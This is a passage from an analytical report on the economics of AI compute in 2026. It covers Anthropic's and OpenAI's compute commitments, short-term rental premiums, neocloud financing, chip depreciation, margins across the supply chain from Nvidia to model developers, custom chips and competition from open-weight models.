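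Later bills are much less certain. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, the commitments average $116 billion a year, 1.7 times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. If every conditional contract due after September 2027 fell in that period and lapsed, the average would drop to $52 billion, but Anthropic would also lose the machines.

Anthropic can afford the first year, since it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice what falls due by September 2027. After that it depends on customers, who have committed to very little spending. Kahn reports that at the end of June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, equal to 15% of the next year's compute commitments. It is offering large customers discounts for multi-year contracts with minimum spending, which would pass some of the risk on to them.

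### What urgency costs

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, just over half its compute bill. Its prospectus says this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, but gives no prices. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives some prices from other companies, in millions of dollars a year per megawatt. Data-centre capacity is usually measured in megawatts, based on electricity use.

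| How long the customer is committed | Contract | Price per megawatt-year |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | CoreWeave's short contracts, third quarter of 2026 | about 40 |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google, estimated by the bank HSBC | 22 to 50 |
| Three years | IREN's recent contracts | more than 20 |
| Five years | Nvidia renting from IREN | 18.2 to 18.7 |
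| Five years or more | Nscale's average | 13.45 |
| Five years | Microsoft renting from IREN | 9.7 |

The shortest contracts cost two to four times as much as the five-year ones. Contract length explains only part of the gap, because the contracts also differ in their chips, their dates, the customers' creditworthiness and how the companies measure megawatts.

The table gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic overpaid. If it paid $22 million per megawatt-year, the bottom of HSBC's range, the same capacity would have cost $3.1 billion to $4.2 billion at Nscale's average price or Nvidia's price, so the premium was $0.8 billion to $1.9 billion. If it paid CoreWeave's price of $40 million, the premium was $2.7 billion to $3.3 billion. Even the lowest of these premiums is larger than Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter.

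Paying the premium may still have made sense, because nobody could deliver a five-year data centre in July and the alternative was to turn customers away. Patel's figure of up to $50 million of revenue per megawatt is a peak, but it is higher than even CoreWeave's price.

The premium also results from Anthropic's cautious planning. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can meet its obligations if demand disappoints. A company that signs long contracts only for the compute it would need in a weak year has to buy the rest at short notice in a strong one. It pays more for that short-term compute, but it lowers the risk of owing money for idle machines.

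### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has signed contracts for about $730.4 billion of compute and Anthropic for $671.5 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Anthropic's figure is lower than the prospectus total because the two do not cover the same agreements. OpenAI owes $300 billion of its total to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. Most of its contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the total it could avoid paying.

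In February, OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July presentation put compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*), though this figure may cover more kinds of spending. Over the same months, OpenAI lowered its forecast of the cash it would use up by 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion. Planned spending can rise while expected cash use falls because partners will finance much of the construction and OpenAI will pay them back over time.

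This arrangement moves risk to the partners. The presentation forecasts OpenAI revenue of $350 billion in 2030, nearly ten times the roughly $36 billion expected for 2026. If OpenAI falls well short, Oracle will still owe its lenders and will have to find new tenants in a market that has just lost one of its biggest customers. In November, Oracle said that its OpenAI contract was fully funded after it raised $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). That funding means Oracle can build the data centres, but it doesn't guarantee that OpenAI can pay for them.

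Investors seem to understand that compute suppliers depend on model developers' revenue. On October 8, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, while investors had been assuming about $70 billion. Part of the difference arose because the two figures counted sales through cloud partners differently. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%, according to another *Adding It Up* article by Cape Fear Advisors (2026). Other news may have contributed to the declines.

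### Companies that build in order to rent

CoreWeave, IREN, Nscale and Lambda are specialist cloud companies, often called neoclouds, that rent out GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. Unlike Amazon or Microsoft, they have little other business to fall back on. A typical neocloud signs up a customer, borrows against the customer's promise to pay, and uses the loan to buy chips.

IREN's contract with Microsoft shows how little a contract can protect a data centre's owner. Per megawatt, the data centre costs $14 million to $16 million and the servers $29 million, or $43 million to $45 million in all. Microsoft pays $48.3 million per megawatt over five years, which leaves $3.3 million to $5.3 million for power, staff and interest. If IREN owed an average of $20 million per megawatt over the five years at 7%, interest alone would come to $7 million. IREN would then make money only if it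 could keep renting out the building, and perhaps the old chips, after Microsoft's contract ends.

A cloud company can borrow more cheaply when its customer has good credit. IREN pays a little over 7% on the $3.6 billion it raised for Microsoft's contract, and 9% on $2.4 billion for customers with weaker credit. It also asks for larger prepayments on its recent contracts, 45% to 55% of the cost of the chips, compared with about a third from Microsoft. A customer that prepays takes back some of the risk, because it could lose the money if the cloud company failed.

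Some of these companies have signed contracts far larger than their annual revenue. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Nscale's largest commitments are 3,133 times its annual revenue, compared with 9.9 times for Oracle. Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay Nscale about $45 billion over six years, but Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the finance. In October, Elon Musk wrote that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue, and predicted that many neoclouds would fail. Musk has an interest in saying this because he runs SpaceX, which competes with neoclouds for tenants. If he is right, Anthropic would probably have to keep buying expensive short-term compute for longer than it plans.

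### Why SpaceX rents to a rival

SpaceX merged with xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in early 2026. In May it agreed to rent a large share of the machines that xAI had built in Memphis to Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic would first pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. By October the companies had expanded the deal, and Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither side can give notice before the initial periods end, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

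SpaceX competes with Anthropic, and refusing to rent it machines during a shortage would have slowed it down. But SpaceX would then have had to find its own use for about 325,000 chips, and it said in its prospectus that it had enough capacity for both its own models and the rental. It called doing both a "dual monetization strategy", according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* (2026). The rent is certain, while the gain from slowing a rival is uncertain and would go partly to OpenAI and Google.

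SpaceX has benefited from this so far. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for $5.03 billion, or 34.5%, of its third-quarter revenue. Anthropic spent almost exactly that amount on short-term compute in the same quarter, though neither company has said that this is the same money. SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company that quarter, driven by its AI business, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

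Musk said in May that the short notice period was SpaceX's idea. It lets SpaceX take the machines back for its own models or rent them to someone else at a higher price. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), when the US securities regulator asked why SpaceX had not published the contracts, the company replied that it was not "substantially dependent" on Anthropic because either side could leave the deal on 90 days' notice. It added that it could easily find other customers.

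The exit clause would mainly protect Anthropic if demand for AI fell, because Anthropic could drop the machines it rents from SpaceX first and keep the cheaper ones it has to pay for anyway. The clause would favour SpaceX if demand stayed strong, because SpaceX could threaten to end the deal to get a higher rent. At full delivery the deal costs $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire third-quarter compute bill, so losing those machines at 90 days' notice would do Anthropic serious harm.

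Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply computing power to Anthropic and also compete with it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could put their own computing needs first, or learn how its business works from its use of their machines. It leases its own equipment through Anthropic Direct partly to depend on them less.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

These companies also invest in Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) reported in May that Google's parent, Alphabet, was investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic, while Anthropic had committed to spend $200 billion with Google over five years. The prospectus has since put the firm minimum at $121.3 billion, with a further $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chip capacity planned for 2028 to 2031.

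Chip makers support their customers beyond selling them chips. Nvidia has invested in Lambda, holds the lease on the building that Lambda will use for Anthropic, and supplies the chips inside it, according to Augment's *Anthropic Signs $35B Cloud Deal With Lambda*. Nvidia is also backing a campus in Ohio tied to OpenAI. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a company set up to buy about $36 billion of Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, with Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips, supporting their value at the end of the lease.

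Nvidia also promises to rent machines from its own customers. At the end of July it had $36 billion of these commitments to cloud companies, which may stop serving Nvidia and sell to others whenever someone offers a better price. Suppose Nvidia agrees to pay $2 an hour for each chip. If the market price is $4, the cloud company rents its chips to someone else. If the price drops to $1, it rents them to Nvidia for $2. The cloud company and its lenders are protected against low rents and still benefit from high ones. When rents are low, Nvidia takes the loss, probably while sales of new chips are weak too.

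People worry that such deals make demand look larger than it is. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a cloud company, which spends the money on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of gross profit, although no money has come in from outside the two companies. If the cloud company finds paying customers, the chip maker's shares in it are worth something and the profit was real, but otherwise the chip maker has given away chips that cost it $4 billion to make.

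Defenders reply that sellers of expensive equipment have long lent to their customers, and that the deals are sound as long as outside customers pay in the end. Anthropic's deals are fairly sound by that test, because its customers pay it more than it spends on compute. Some of those customers are also its suppliers, which slightly weakens the point. Even if Alphabet invested the full $40 billion and all of it came back as rent, that would be a third of the minimum Anthropic owes Google. OpenAI's deals are weaker by the same test, because its revenue covers less than half of its costs and investors pay the rest.

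The reply does not remove the concentration of risk. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose a tenant, its shares in the company and a large customer for its chips at once, whereas a company that only rented machines to Anthropic would lose just a tenant.

### Rents in 2026 and the life of a chip

Rents rose during 2026. CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25% across its chip types in July. By the end of November, the implied rental price was $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200 and $10.85 for the newer B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Other measures are lower. The median advertised rent for the newest group of chips was $5.45 an hour that month in Sarı's index, and Anthropic's June terms with SpaceX came to about $5.27 per chip-hour. The outlook for rents matters most to chip owners, because they have to earn back the purchase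 price before the chips wear out or become obsolete.

Estimates of how long that takes vary. The cost estimates discussed earlier spread the price of a chip over two years (*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*), three (Zhuang and colleagues) or five (Goedecke). A $40,000 chip that runs all the time costs $1.52 an hour over three years and 76 cents an hour over six. The choice also changes reported profits. A company with $100 billion of chips would record $33 billion of depreciation a year over three years but $17 billion over six, with the same cash spent.

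Chips may have short useful lives because newer ones are so much better. SemiAnalysis's figures for DeepSeek-R1 imply that a GB200 chip can produce about 11 times as many tokens an hour as an H100. If anyone could get a GB200 chip at its estimated cost of $1.86 an hour, an H100 would be worth only about 16 cents an hour. An H100 and its share of the server might use 10 cents of electricity an hour, so running it would hardly be worthwhile.

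For now, old chips still rent for high prices. October's transaction price for an H100 was $2.74 an hour, about 17 times those 16 cents, four years after Nvidia launched the chip. CoreWeave has renewed a contract for A100s, an older generation, for three more years on terms it normally gives for one year. Old chips can still run small models cheaply, and customers who cannot get new chips will pay for old ones.

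Both sides can therefore be right, depending on how long the shortage lasts. A company that assumes its chips will last six years is betting that new chips will stay scarce, or that there will be enough work that old chips do well. This bet tends to fail at the same time as the industry's other bets, because a fall in demand for AI would free up new chips and make old ones nearly worthless.

### Compute futures

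A compute future is a contract that pays out according to what a chip rents for at a later date. Suppose a cloud company sells futures on a million H100-hours in December 2027 at $2.50. If the rent turns out to be $1.50, the buyer pays the company $1 for each hour, which makes up for its lower rents. If the rent is $4, the company pays the buyer $1.50 an hour but earns more from its chips. A developer that expects to rent machines could buy the same contract to protect itself against a price rise. Each side would know its price in advance without signing a long lease with the other.

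The difficulty with compute futures is agreeing on how to measure rent. EconoTimes found that advertised H100 rents in mid-October were 29% higher than the rents actually paid, so a futures contract tied to one measure could leave a company exposed to the other. Rents for different chips can also move in opposite directions. In the last full week of November, the B200's rent rose by 4.7% while the B300's fell by 5.7%, so a company that owned B300s and hedged by selling B200 futures would have lost money on both the chips and the futures.

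A future also pays out cash and does not deliver machines. A developer that held one in July 2026 and could not find chips would have received money to cover the higher price, but would still have had to turn customers away. A developer that fears a shortage more than a price rise is therefore likely to keep signing long contracts.

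## Will chip makers and compute providers keep the largest profits?

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined operating loss of about $14 billion. That autumn, Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them, reported record profits, as did the memory makers SK hynix and Micron.

The table compares these companies' latest quarters with those of the two developers and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, in billions of dollars. The figures come from NVIDIA's results of November 17; SK hynix (2026); 박 (2026), *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*, for Micron; 박 (2026), *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, for TSMC; and Tunguz (2026), *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, for CoreWeave. SK hynix's figures are converted at the exchange rate in Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*.

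| Company | Quarter to the end of | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | October | 115.8 | 77.5 | 67% |
| SK hynix | September | 78.8 | 62.8 | 80% |
| Micron | August | 54.2 | 43.8 | 81% |
| TSMC | September | 46.7 | 27.4 | 59% |
| CoreWeave | September | 3.7 | 0.2 | 6% |
| Anthropic | September | 17.0 | −0.6 | −3% |
| OpenAI | September | 10.0 | −13.5 | −135% |

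After interest, tax and other items, Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion and CoreWeave lost $709 million. This comparison leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Google because they do not report profit from AI separately from the rest of their cloud business.

The four chip companies made a combined operating profit of about $211 billion, nearly eight times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of that profit came from phones, cars and ordinary computers. At Micron, for example, the two units that serve data centres and clouds brought in only 63% of revenue. But data centres supplied 93% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had paid all their revenue to Nvidia, it would have covered only about a third of Nvidia's operating profit. Most of the money must therefore come from companies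 that are buying machines for future customers or for their own products.

### Apollo's comparison of margins

The investment firm Apollo (2026) argued in August that this pattern is a warning. In most industries, companies that sell directly to the final customer tend to earn higher margins, but Apollo found that in AI, margins rise with distance from the customer. Its chief economist, Torsten Slok, sorted 26 companies into four groups and averaged the profit margins in each. Chip and equipment makers averaged 41%, and model and application companies averaged −59%. Slok concluded that the chip makers' profits are "funded by investors rather than earned from customers" and will last only while investors keep covering the developers' losses.

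The method limits what the two averages can show. Every company counts equally, so AMD and Marvell weigh as much as Nvidia. Weighted by revenue, the four chip companies in the table had a margin of about 72%. The models and applications group contains no application companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo used estimates for OpenAI's first quarter and Anthropic's second, when Anthropic made a profit, so the −59% almost entirely reflects OpenAI's losses. The compute group mixes Amazon and CoreWeave with Dell and Foxconn, which assemble hardware, so its average would not show how profitable renting out machines is.

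Slok is also only partly right about who pays. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue came from "hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud and internet companies. These companies earn large profits from advertising, software and ordinary cloud services. Vontobel notes that their operating cash flow still funds most of the construction boom, though their planned spending for 2026 uses up nearly all of that cash flow. Much of the money does come from customers, but they are paying for search ads and office software. Shareholders will accept that only as long as they expect AI to earn the money back.

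### Where $100 of Anthropic's revenue goes

For every $100 of revenue in the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $58 on compute and infrastructure, including training, and another $45 on everything else, so it lost $3. The $58 went mainly to compute providers, which passed part of it on to chip makers. No published accounts show how they divided it, but the prices already given allow a rough estimate.

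This estimate assumes that servers cost $29 million per megawatt, as in IREN's contract with Microsoft, and are worth nothing after five years, so they cost $5.8 million a year. Tunguz's figures add about $2.0 million a year for data-centre space and $0.8 million for electricity. CoreWeave's interest bill works out at $2.1 million. The estimate also assumes that Nvidia receives four-fifths of the server price and keeps its usual operating margin of 67%.

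The long-term rent in the table is $9.7 million per megawatt a year, which is what Microsoft pays IREN. The short-term rent is $22 million, the low end of HSBC's estimate for SpaceX's deals. About half of Anthropic's compute bill was for short-term capacity. The table divides the $58, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| | All at the long-term price | Half at each price | All at the short-term price |
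|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $35 | $25 | $15 |
| Building and electricity | $17 | $12 | $7 |
| Provider's interest | $13 | $9 | $6 |
| Left for the provider's staff and profit | −$6 | $12 | $30 |
| Nvidia's operating profit (part of the servers row) | $19 | $13 | $8 |

Under Anthropic's third-quarter mix of contracts, Nvidia and the compute provider earn similar amounts from the $58. At long-term prices, Nvidia earns much more than the provider, which cannot cover its interest unless the machines and buildings are still worth something after five years. The provider earns more than Nvidia only when its customer needs machines urgently. Nvidia pays about $5 of the middle column's $25 to suppliers such as TSMC and SK hynix, which keep more than half of that $5 as operating profit.

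The price of the servers is the weakest assumption. Servers make up about two-thirds of IREN's construction cost, and Johnny Opinion Press' *The AI boom is a $700B order book* gives the same share for computing equipment at Microsoft. The Machine Behind AI puts servers and their chips at 45% to 50% of spending at the four largest clouds. If servers were half of IREN's cost, the middle column would show $19 for them instead of $25. If the short-term machines were newer and cost 50% more, the server figure would be $29.

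Anthropic also runs much of its work on chips that Google and Amazon designed. In those cases, part of the amount shown for Nvidia in the table stays with the cloud company. If the cloud companies' cut of marketplace sales is as assumed earlier, they also receive almost $10 of the other $45.

Tunguz's own estimate gives compute providers a larger share than this. He divides the gross profit in the chain from power plant to application, assigning 40% to applications, 28% to specialist clouds, 24% to companies that run the models, 5% to data-centre operators and 3% to power. The estimate leaves out chip makers because it calculates the clouds' 28% before depreciation, the yearly cost of machines they have already bought. CoreWeave's depreciation was $1.89 billion in the quarter, or 52% of its revenue. Subtracting it cuts the 28% to about 9%, and subtracting interest removes nearly all of that.

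### Why scarcity pays some suppliers more than others

Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and five buyers would pay $60,000, $50,000, $40,000, $30,000 and $20,000 for one. If several makers can each supply all five buyers, they undercut one another until the price is close to $10,000. If there is only one maker and it can produce just three of the same chip, the top three buyers have to outbid the fourth, so the price ends up between $30,000 and $40,000. The maker then earns at least $20,000 on each chip.

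Memory makers come close to this example. Between the summers of 2025 and 2026, Micron's quarterly revenue rose by $42.9 billion and its costs by only $2.8 billion, so its operating margin rose from 32% to 81%. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) attributes the company's 87% gross margin to rising prices. The shortage has spread to memory for personal computers. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that Micron's consumer business shipped less memory in the quarter and that price increases drove its revenue.

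In June, Apollo's *The Growing Compute Shortage* (2026) reported that GPUs and power were scarce, memory prices were surging and TSMC had almost no spare capacity. These shortages did not raise every supplier's profits equally. TSMC's operating margin fell from 60.3% in the second quarter (TSMC, 2026) to 58.7% in the third. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall in its gross margin to growing shipments from its newest manufacturing process. TSMC could probably charge more for such scarce capacity, so a shortage does not greatly increase a supplier's profits unless the supplier also raises its prices.

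Nvidia is also a customer in these markets. It expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, which would reduce its gross profit by about $4 billion on forecast revenue of $130 billion. The likely reasons include more expensive memory and the cost of launching its Vera Rubin machines.

Chip makers have an advantage over compute providers because so few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors, and SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. A new factory takes years to build and more years to get running well. A company that wants to rent out AI machines mainly needs a site, a power supply and a loan, so companies have entered from other industries, including IREN from bitcoin mining and SpaceX from rockets. Apollo, which published the comparison of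 margins, has itself become a very large buyer of AI chips, according to Campbell's article *Apollo Is Vastly Outspending the Neoclouds on AI Chips*. SpaceX's plan to lease $40 billion of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips prompted the article.

Compute providers can still charge high prices while new data centres are unfinished. CoreWeave's chief executive said in November that new contracts of four to five years were moving towards $20 million to $25 million per megawatt a year. The company's existing machines earned about $9 million per megawatt a year, because it had signed most of its contracts before prices rose.

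Companies that already own machines gain most when rents rise. A provider that has to buy new machines pays Nvidia's current price, which Nvidia can raise when it sees what its customers are earning. Higher rents therefore increase compute providers' profits for a few years, and chip makers' profits for as long as providers keep buying.

### How the large clouds earn by reselling models

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also profit from selling other companies' models to their business customers, a source of profit that most specialist clouds lack. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, examines this business. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers Claude and other models through a service called Bedrock. AWS bills customers for Claude, but Anthropic is the seller. SemiAnalysis understands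 that Amazon receives a flat fee for the machines, a share of the revenue, and extra payments when sales pass certain levels.

Rental plus a share of token revenue can earn Amazon more than plain rental. Suppose, as an invented example, that a megawatt costs Amazon $8 million a year to run and Amazon charges $10 million for the machines, for a margin of 20%. If it also receives 20% of token revenue, and the megawatt produces $26 million of tokens a year, Amazon takes in $15.2 million and its margin is 47%. At $42 million of tokens, the margin is 57%. The machines cost the same in every case, so most of each extra dollar is profit.

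SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic earned about $26 million per megawatt through Bedrock in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon's operating margin on the service was about 55%. Bedrock was about 4% of AWS's revenue but accounted for 30% of the yearly increase in its gross profit. AWS's overall operating margin rose by 2.13 percentage points from the previous quarter, while Microsoft's was falling and Oracle and CoreWeave earned less than investors expected. These are outside estimates, and SemiAnalysis sells the financial model behind them, but Amazon's own accounts show that AWS's margin rose.

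Amazon also takes more risk than in an ordinary rental, because no customer has committed to paying for the machines for five years. If demand for Claude fell, Amazon would have idle machines that no one was paying for.

Resale makes reported revenue harder to interpret because Anthropic books these sales gross, including Amazon's share. The next table compares gross booking with net booking, which excludes that share, for the invented contract at $26 million of tokens. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

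| | Gross booking | Net booking |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Anthropic's revenue | 26.0 | 20.8 |
| Anthropic's payments to Amazon, counted as costs | 15.2 | 10.0 |
| Anthropic's gross profit | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Anthropic's gross margin | 42% | 52% |
| Amazon's revenue | 15.2 | 15.2 |

Anthropic keeps $10.8 million either way, but gross booking makes its revenue look 25% larger and its margin ten points lower. Adding Amazon's revenue to Anthropic's gives $41.2 million of "AI revenue" from $26 million of customer spending.

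Google Cloud's profits include sales of Gemini tokens but not the cost of the shared AI research behind Gemini, which its parent, Alphabet, records at group level. That cost was $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $3.0 billion a year earlier. SemiAnalysis therefore calls the rise in Google Cloud's margin an illusion. This is a fair criticism of Google's AI profits as a whole, but it does not apply to the profit Google makes by renting machines to Anthropic.

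### Custom chips

The most direct threat to Nvidia comes from customers that design their own chips. Google has its TPU and Amazon has Trainium, which by November 2025 handled more than half of the tokens on Bedrock. TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* reports that OpenAI planned to start using Jalapeño, an inference chip it is developing with Broadcom, by the end of 2026.

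A chip that Nvidia sells for $40,000 costs it about $10,000 to supply, so a large buyer can save a lot of money by designing its own chip, even a slower one. How much slower depends on whether power and buildings are scarce. On the earlier figures, a megawatt of Nvidia servers costs $5.8 million a year, and the building and electricity cost another $2.8 million. If custom servers cost half as much as Nvidia's, the total falls from $8.6 million to $5.7 million. When the buyer can build as many data centres as it likes, the custom chip is then cheaper per token as long as it produces at least 66% as many tokens per megawatt.

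In a power shortage, the company has a limited number of megawatts and can rent out each one for $22 million a year if it uses Nvidia's chips. A custom chip that did 66% of the work would reduce that revenue by about $7.5 million and save only $2.9 million in costs. It would have to do at least 87% of the work to be worth using. The shortage therefore protects Nvidia as well as the compute providers, and custom chips will be a bigger threat to Nvidia when it ends.

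Nvidia's sales so far show only faint signs of the threat from customers' own chips. Its revenue from data-centre customers outside the hyperscale group rose 195% in a year, which implies growth of about 71% for hyperscale customers. The slower-growing hyperscale group includes Google and Amazon, which have the most advanced chips of their own. But 71% is still very fast, and the gap is partly because the large clouds now rent machines from specialist clouds that buy from Nvidia.

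Custom chips threaten TSMC and the memory makers much less than they threaten Nvidia. TSMC manufactures Google's and Amazon's designs as well as Nvidia's, and all of these chips need fast memory. If Google replaces an Nvidia chip with a TPU, Nvidia loses a sale and Broadcom, Google's partner, gains one, but TSMC still makes the chip.

Nvidia has responded by encouraging people to use models that run well on its chips. It publishes its own open-weight models, called Nemotron, along with their training data. In November it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the site where many developers download open-weight models. TechTalks points out that Nvidia can afford to give models away because everyone who downloads one needs hardware to run it.

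### A few large buyers and the risk of a slowdown

Hyperscale customers account for 56% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If they cut their purchases by 25%, Nvidia would lose $15 billion of revenue per quarter and, with its other costs unchanged, nearly 15% of its operating profit. Buyers this large could also push for lower prices, but they have little power to do so while other customers are waiting for the same chips.

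Chip sales are especially sensitive to a slowdown because they depend on how fast the stock of machines is growing. For example, a cloud company that has 100,000 chips and replaces a fifth of them every year would buy 70,000 to expand by 50%, including 20,000 replacements. If it expanded by only 10% the following year, it would buy 45,000, including 30,000 replacements. Its orders would fall by about 36% even though it was still adding chips.

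Long contracts protect compute providers from slower growth until the contracts end. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion of bonds that financed specialist clouds vulnerable if token prices don't keep up. Rogelberg (2026), in *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn’t make sense*, reports a similar warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, that disappointing returns could cause lenders to pull back suddenly and that borrowers along the supply chain would then struggle to repay their debts.

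Nvidia has also made large supply commitments, which rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. The new total is more than 13 times the cost of the goods it sold that quarter, so at the current pace it would take over three years to use the supply. The commitments make sense if sales keep growing. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue to rise by about 75% in the year to January 2028.

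Memory makers have passed some of their risk to customers through long-term agreements. Nam reports that these cover more than half of SK hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028, and that the company expects the shortage to last through 2030. Suppliers have a reason to forecast shortages, because customers who believe them sign sooner. Many earlier memory booms ended when new factories opened, and both SK hynix and Micron lost money in 2023.

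Opinions differ on whether a compute glut is near. Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited* suggests that demand may look unlimited only when compute is effectively free. Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* finds no financial return from AI so far for non-tech companies. If customers stop increasing their spending, AI developers will eventually stop renting more machines. But the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose by almost half in the third quarter, much faster than the business spending that Ramp tracks.

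Construction delays also make a glut less likely in the near term. Vontobel cites an estimate by the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, that about half of recently announced large projects will be late or not go ahead. Vontobel also reports that Microsoft had $80 billion of cloud orders it could not fill for lack of power.

A slowdown would probably reduce Nvidia's profits first, but the specialist clouds would be most at risk of failing. Half of Nvidia's quarterly operating profit would still exceed the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, while CoreWeave, a specialist cloud, already makes a loss after interest. The large clouds' risk falls between Nvidia's and the specialists', because they could use surplus machines for their own products and pay their debts from other income.

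### The fall in chip shares

Investors became less confident in chip makers in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, 2026). Nvidia's shares fell about 13% after its November results, even though its revenue had doubled in a year (AiSeek, *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue*, 2026).

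Share prices depend on many years of expected profit, so they can fall while current profits rise. A company that earns $10 billion a year for ten years earns $100 billion. If investors come to expect six such years followed by four at half the profit, the total falls to $80 billion, a drop of 20%, although this year's earnings are the same. The fall in chip shares is therefore consistent with investors expecting the shortage to end sooner than they had thought. Nvidia also had its own problems, including an accounting investigation by the US securities regulator and the departure of its founder, Jensen Huang, as chief executive.

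Vontobel suggests watching more direct signs of whether supply is catching up, namely the availability of power, changes to the large clouds' spending plans, chip resale prices and how long owners expect to use their chips. Rents are another sign, and in late 2026 high prices for both new contracts and old chips still pointed to a shortage.

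## Can model developers keep a margin against open-weight rivals?

In the long run, chip makers and compute providers can earn large profits from AI only if model developers can afford to keep renting machines. To do that, developers need to charge well above what their tokens cost to serve. Open-weight models make this harder because anyone with suitable machines can sell tokens from them, and customers who find Claude or GPT too expensive can buy those tokens instead.

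### The case against the developers

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture*, an essay from spring 2026, that AI investors are wrong to bet that whoever has the most capable model will keep most of the value it creates. They expect the value to go elsewhere, because developers' customers can leave at any moment and their suppliers face little competition.

Older internet companies kept their customers through network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it. Someone who leaves Facebook loses touch with the friends who stay, but a programmer can replace one model with another just by changing a setting. Even a company that has fine-tuned a model, which means training it further on the company's own examples, can use those examples again with another developer's model.

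If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all raised their prices, many customers could move to slightly weaker open-weight models, which limits what the three companies can charge. When the essay appeared, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 per million output tokens, while MiniMax M2.5, which the essay calls the most used Chinese model, cost $1.15.

Developers cannot play their suppliers off against one another in the same way. AI chips took up 9% of the output of TSMC's N3 manufacturing process in 2025, and the essay cites a forecast of 60% for 2026 and 90% for 2027. Nvidia and the large clouds have multi-year contracts for that capacity and for memory, which a newcomer could not quickly match.

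Garicano and Saa-Requejo add that profitable developers have to spend their profits on the next model, because the cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. They compare this with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed a rescue because it had spent its revenue from the scanner on staying ahead of competitors.

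The MiniMax comparison is weaker evidence of a price ceiling than it seems. Opus 4.6 cost almost 22 times as much and still sold well, so most of its customers either did not know about MiniMax or did not think it could do the same work. Open-weight models limit what other developers can charge only if customers see the two as close substitutes.

### A large price gap and a small market share

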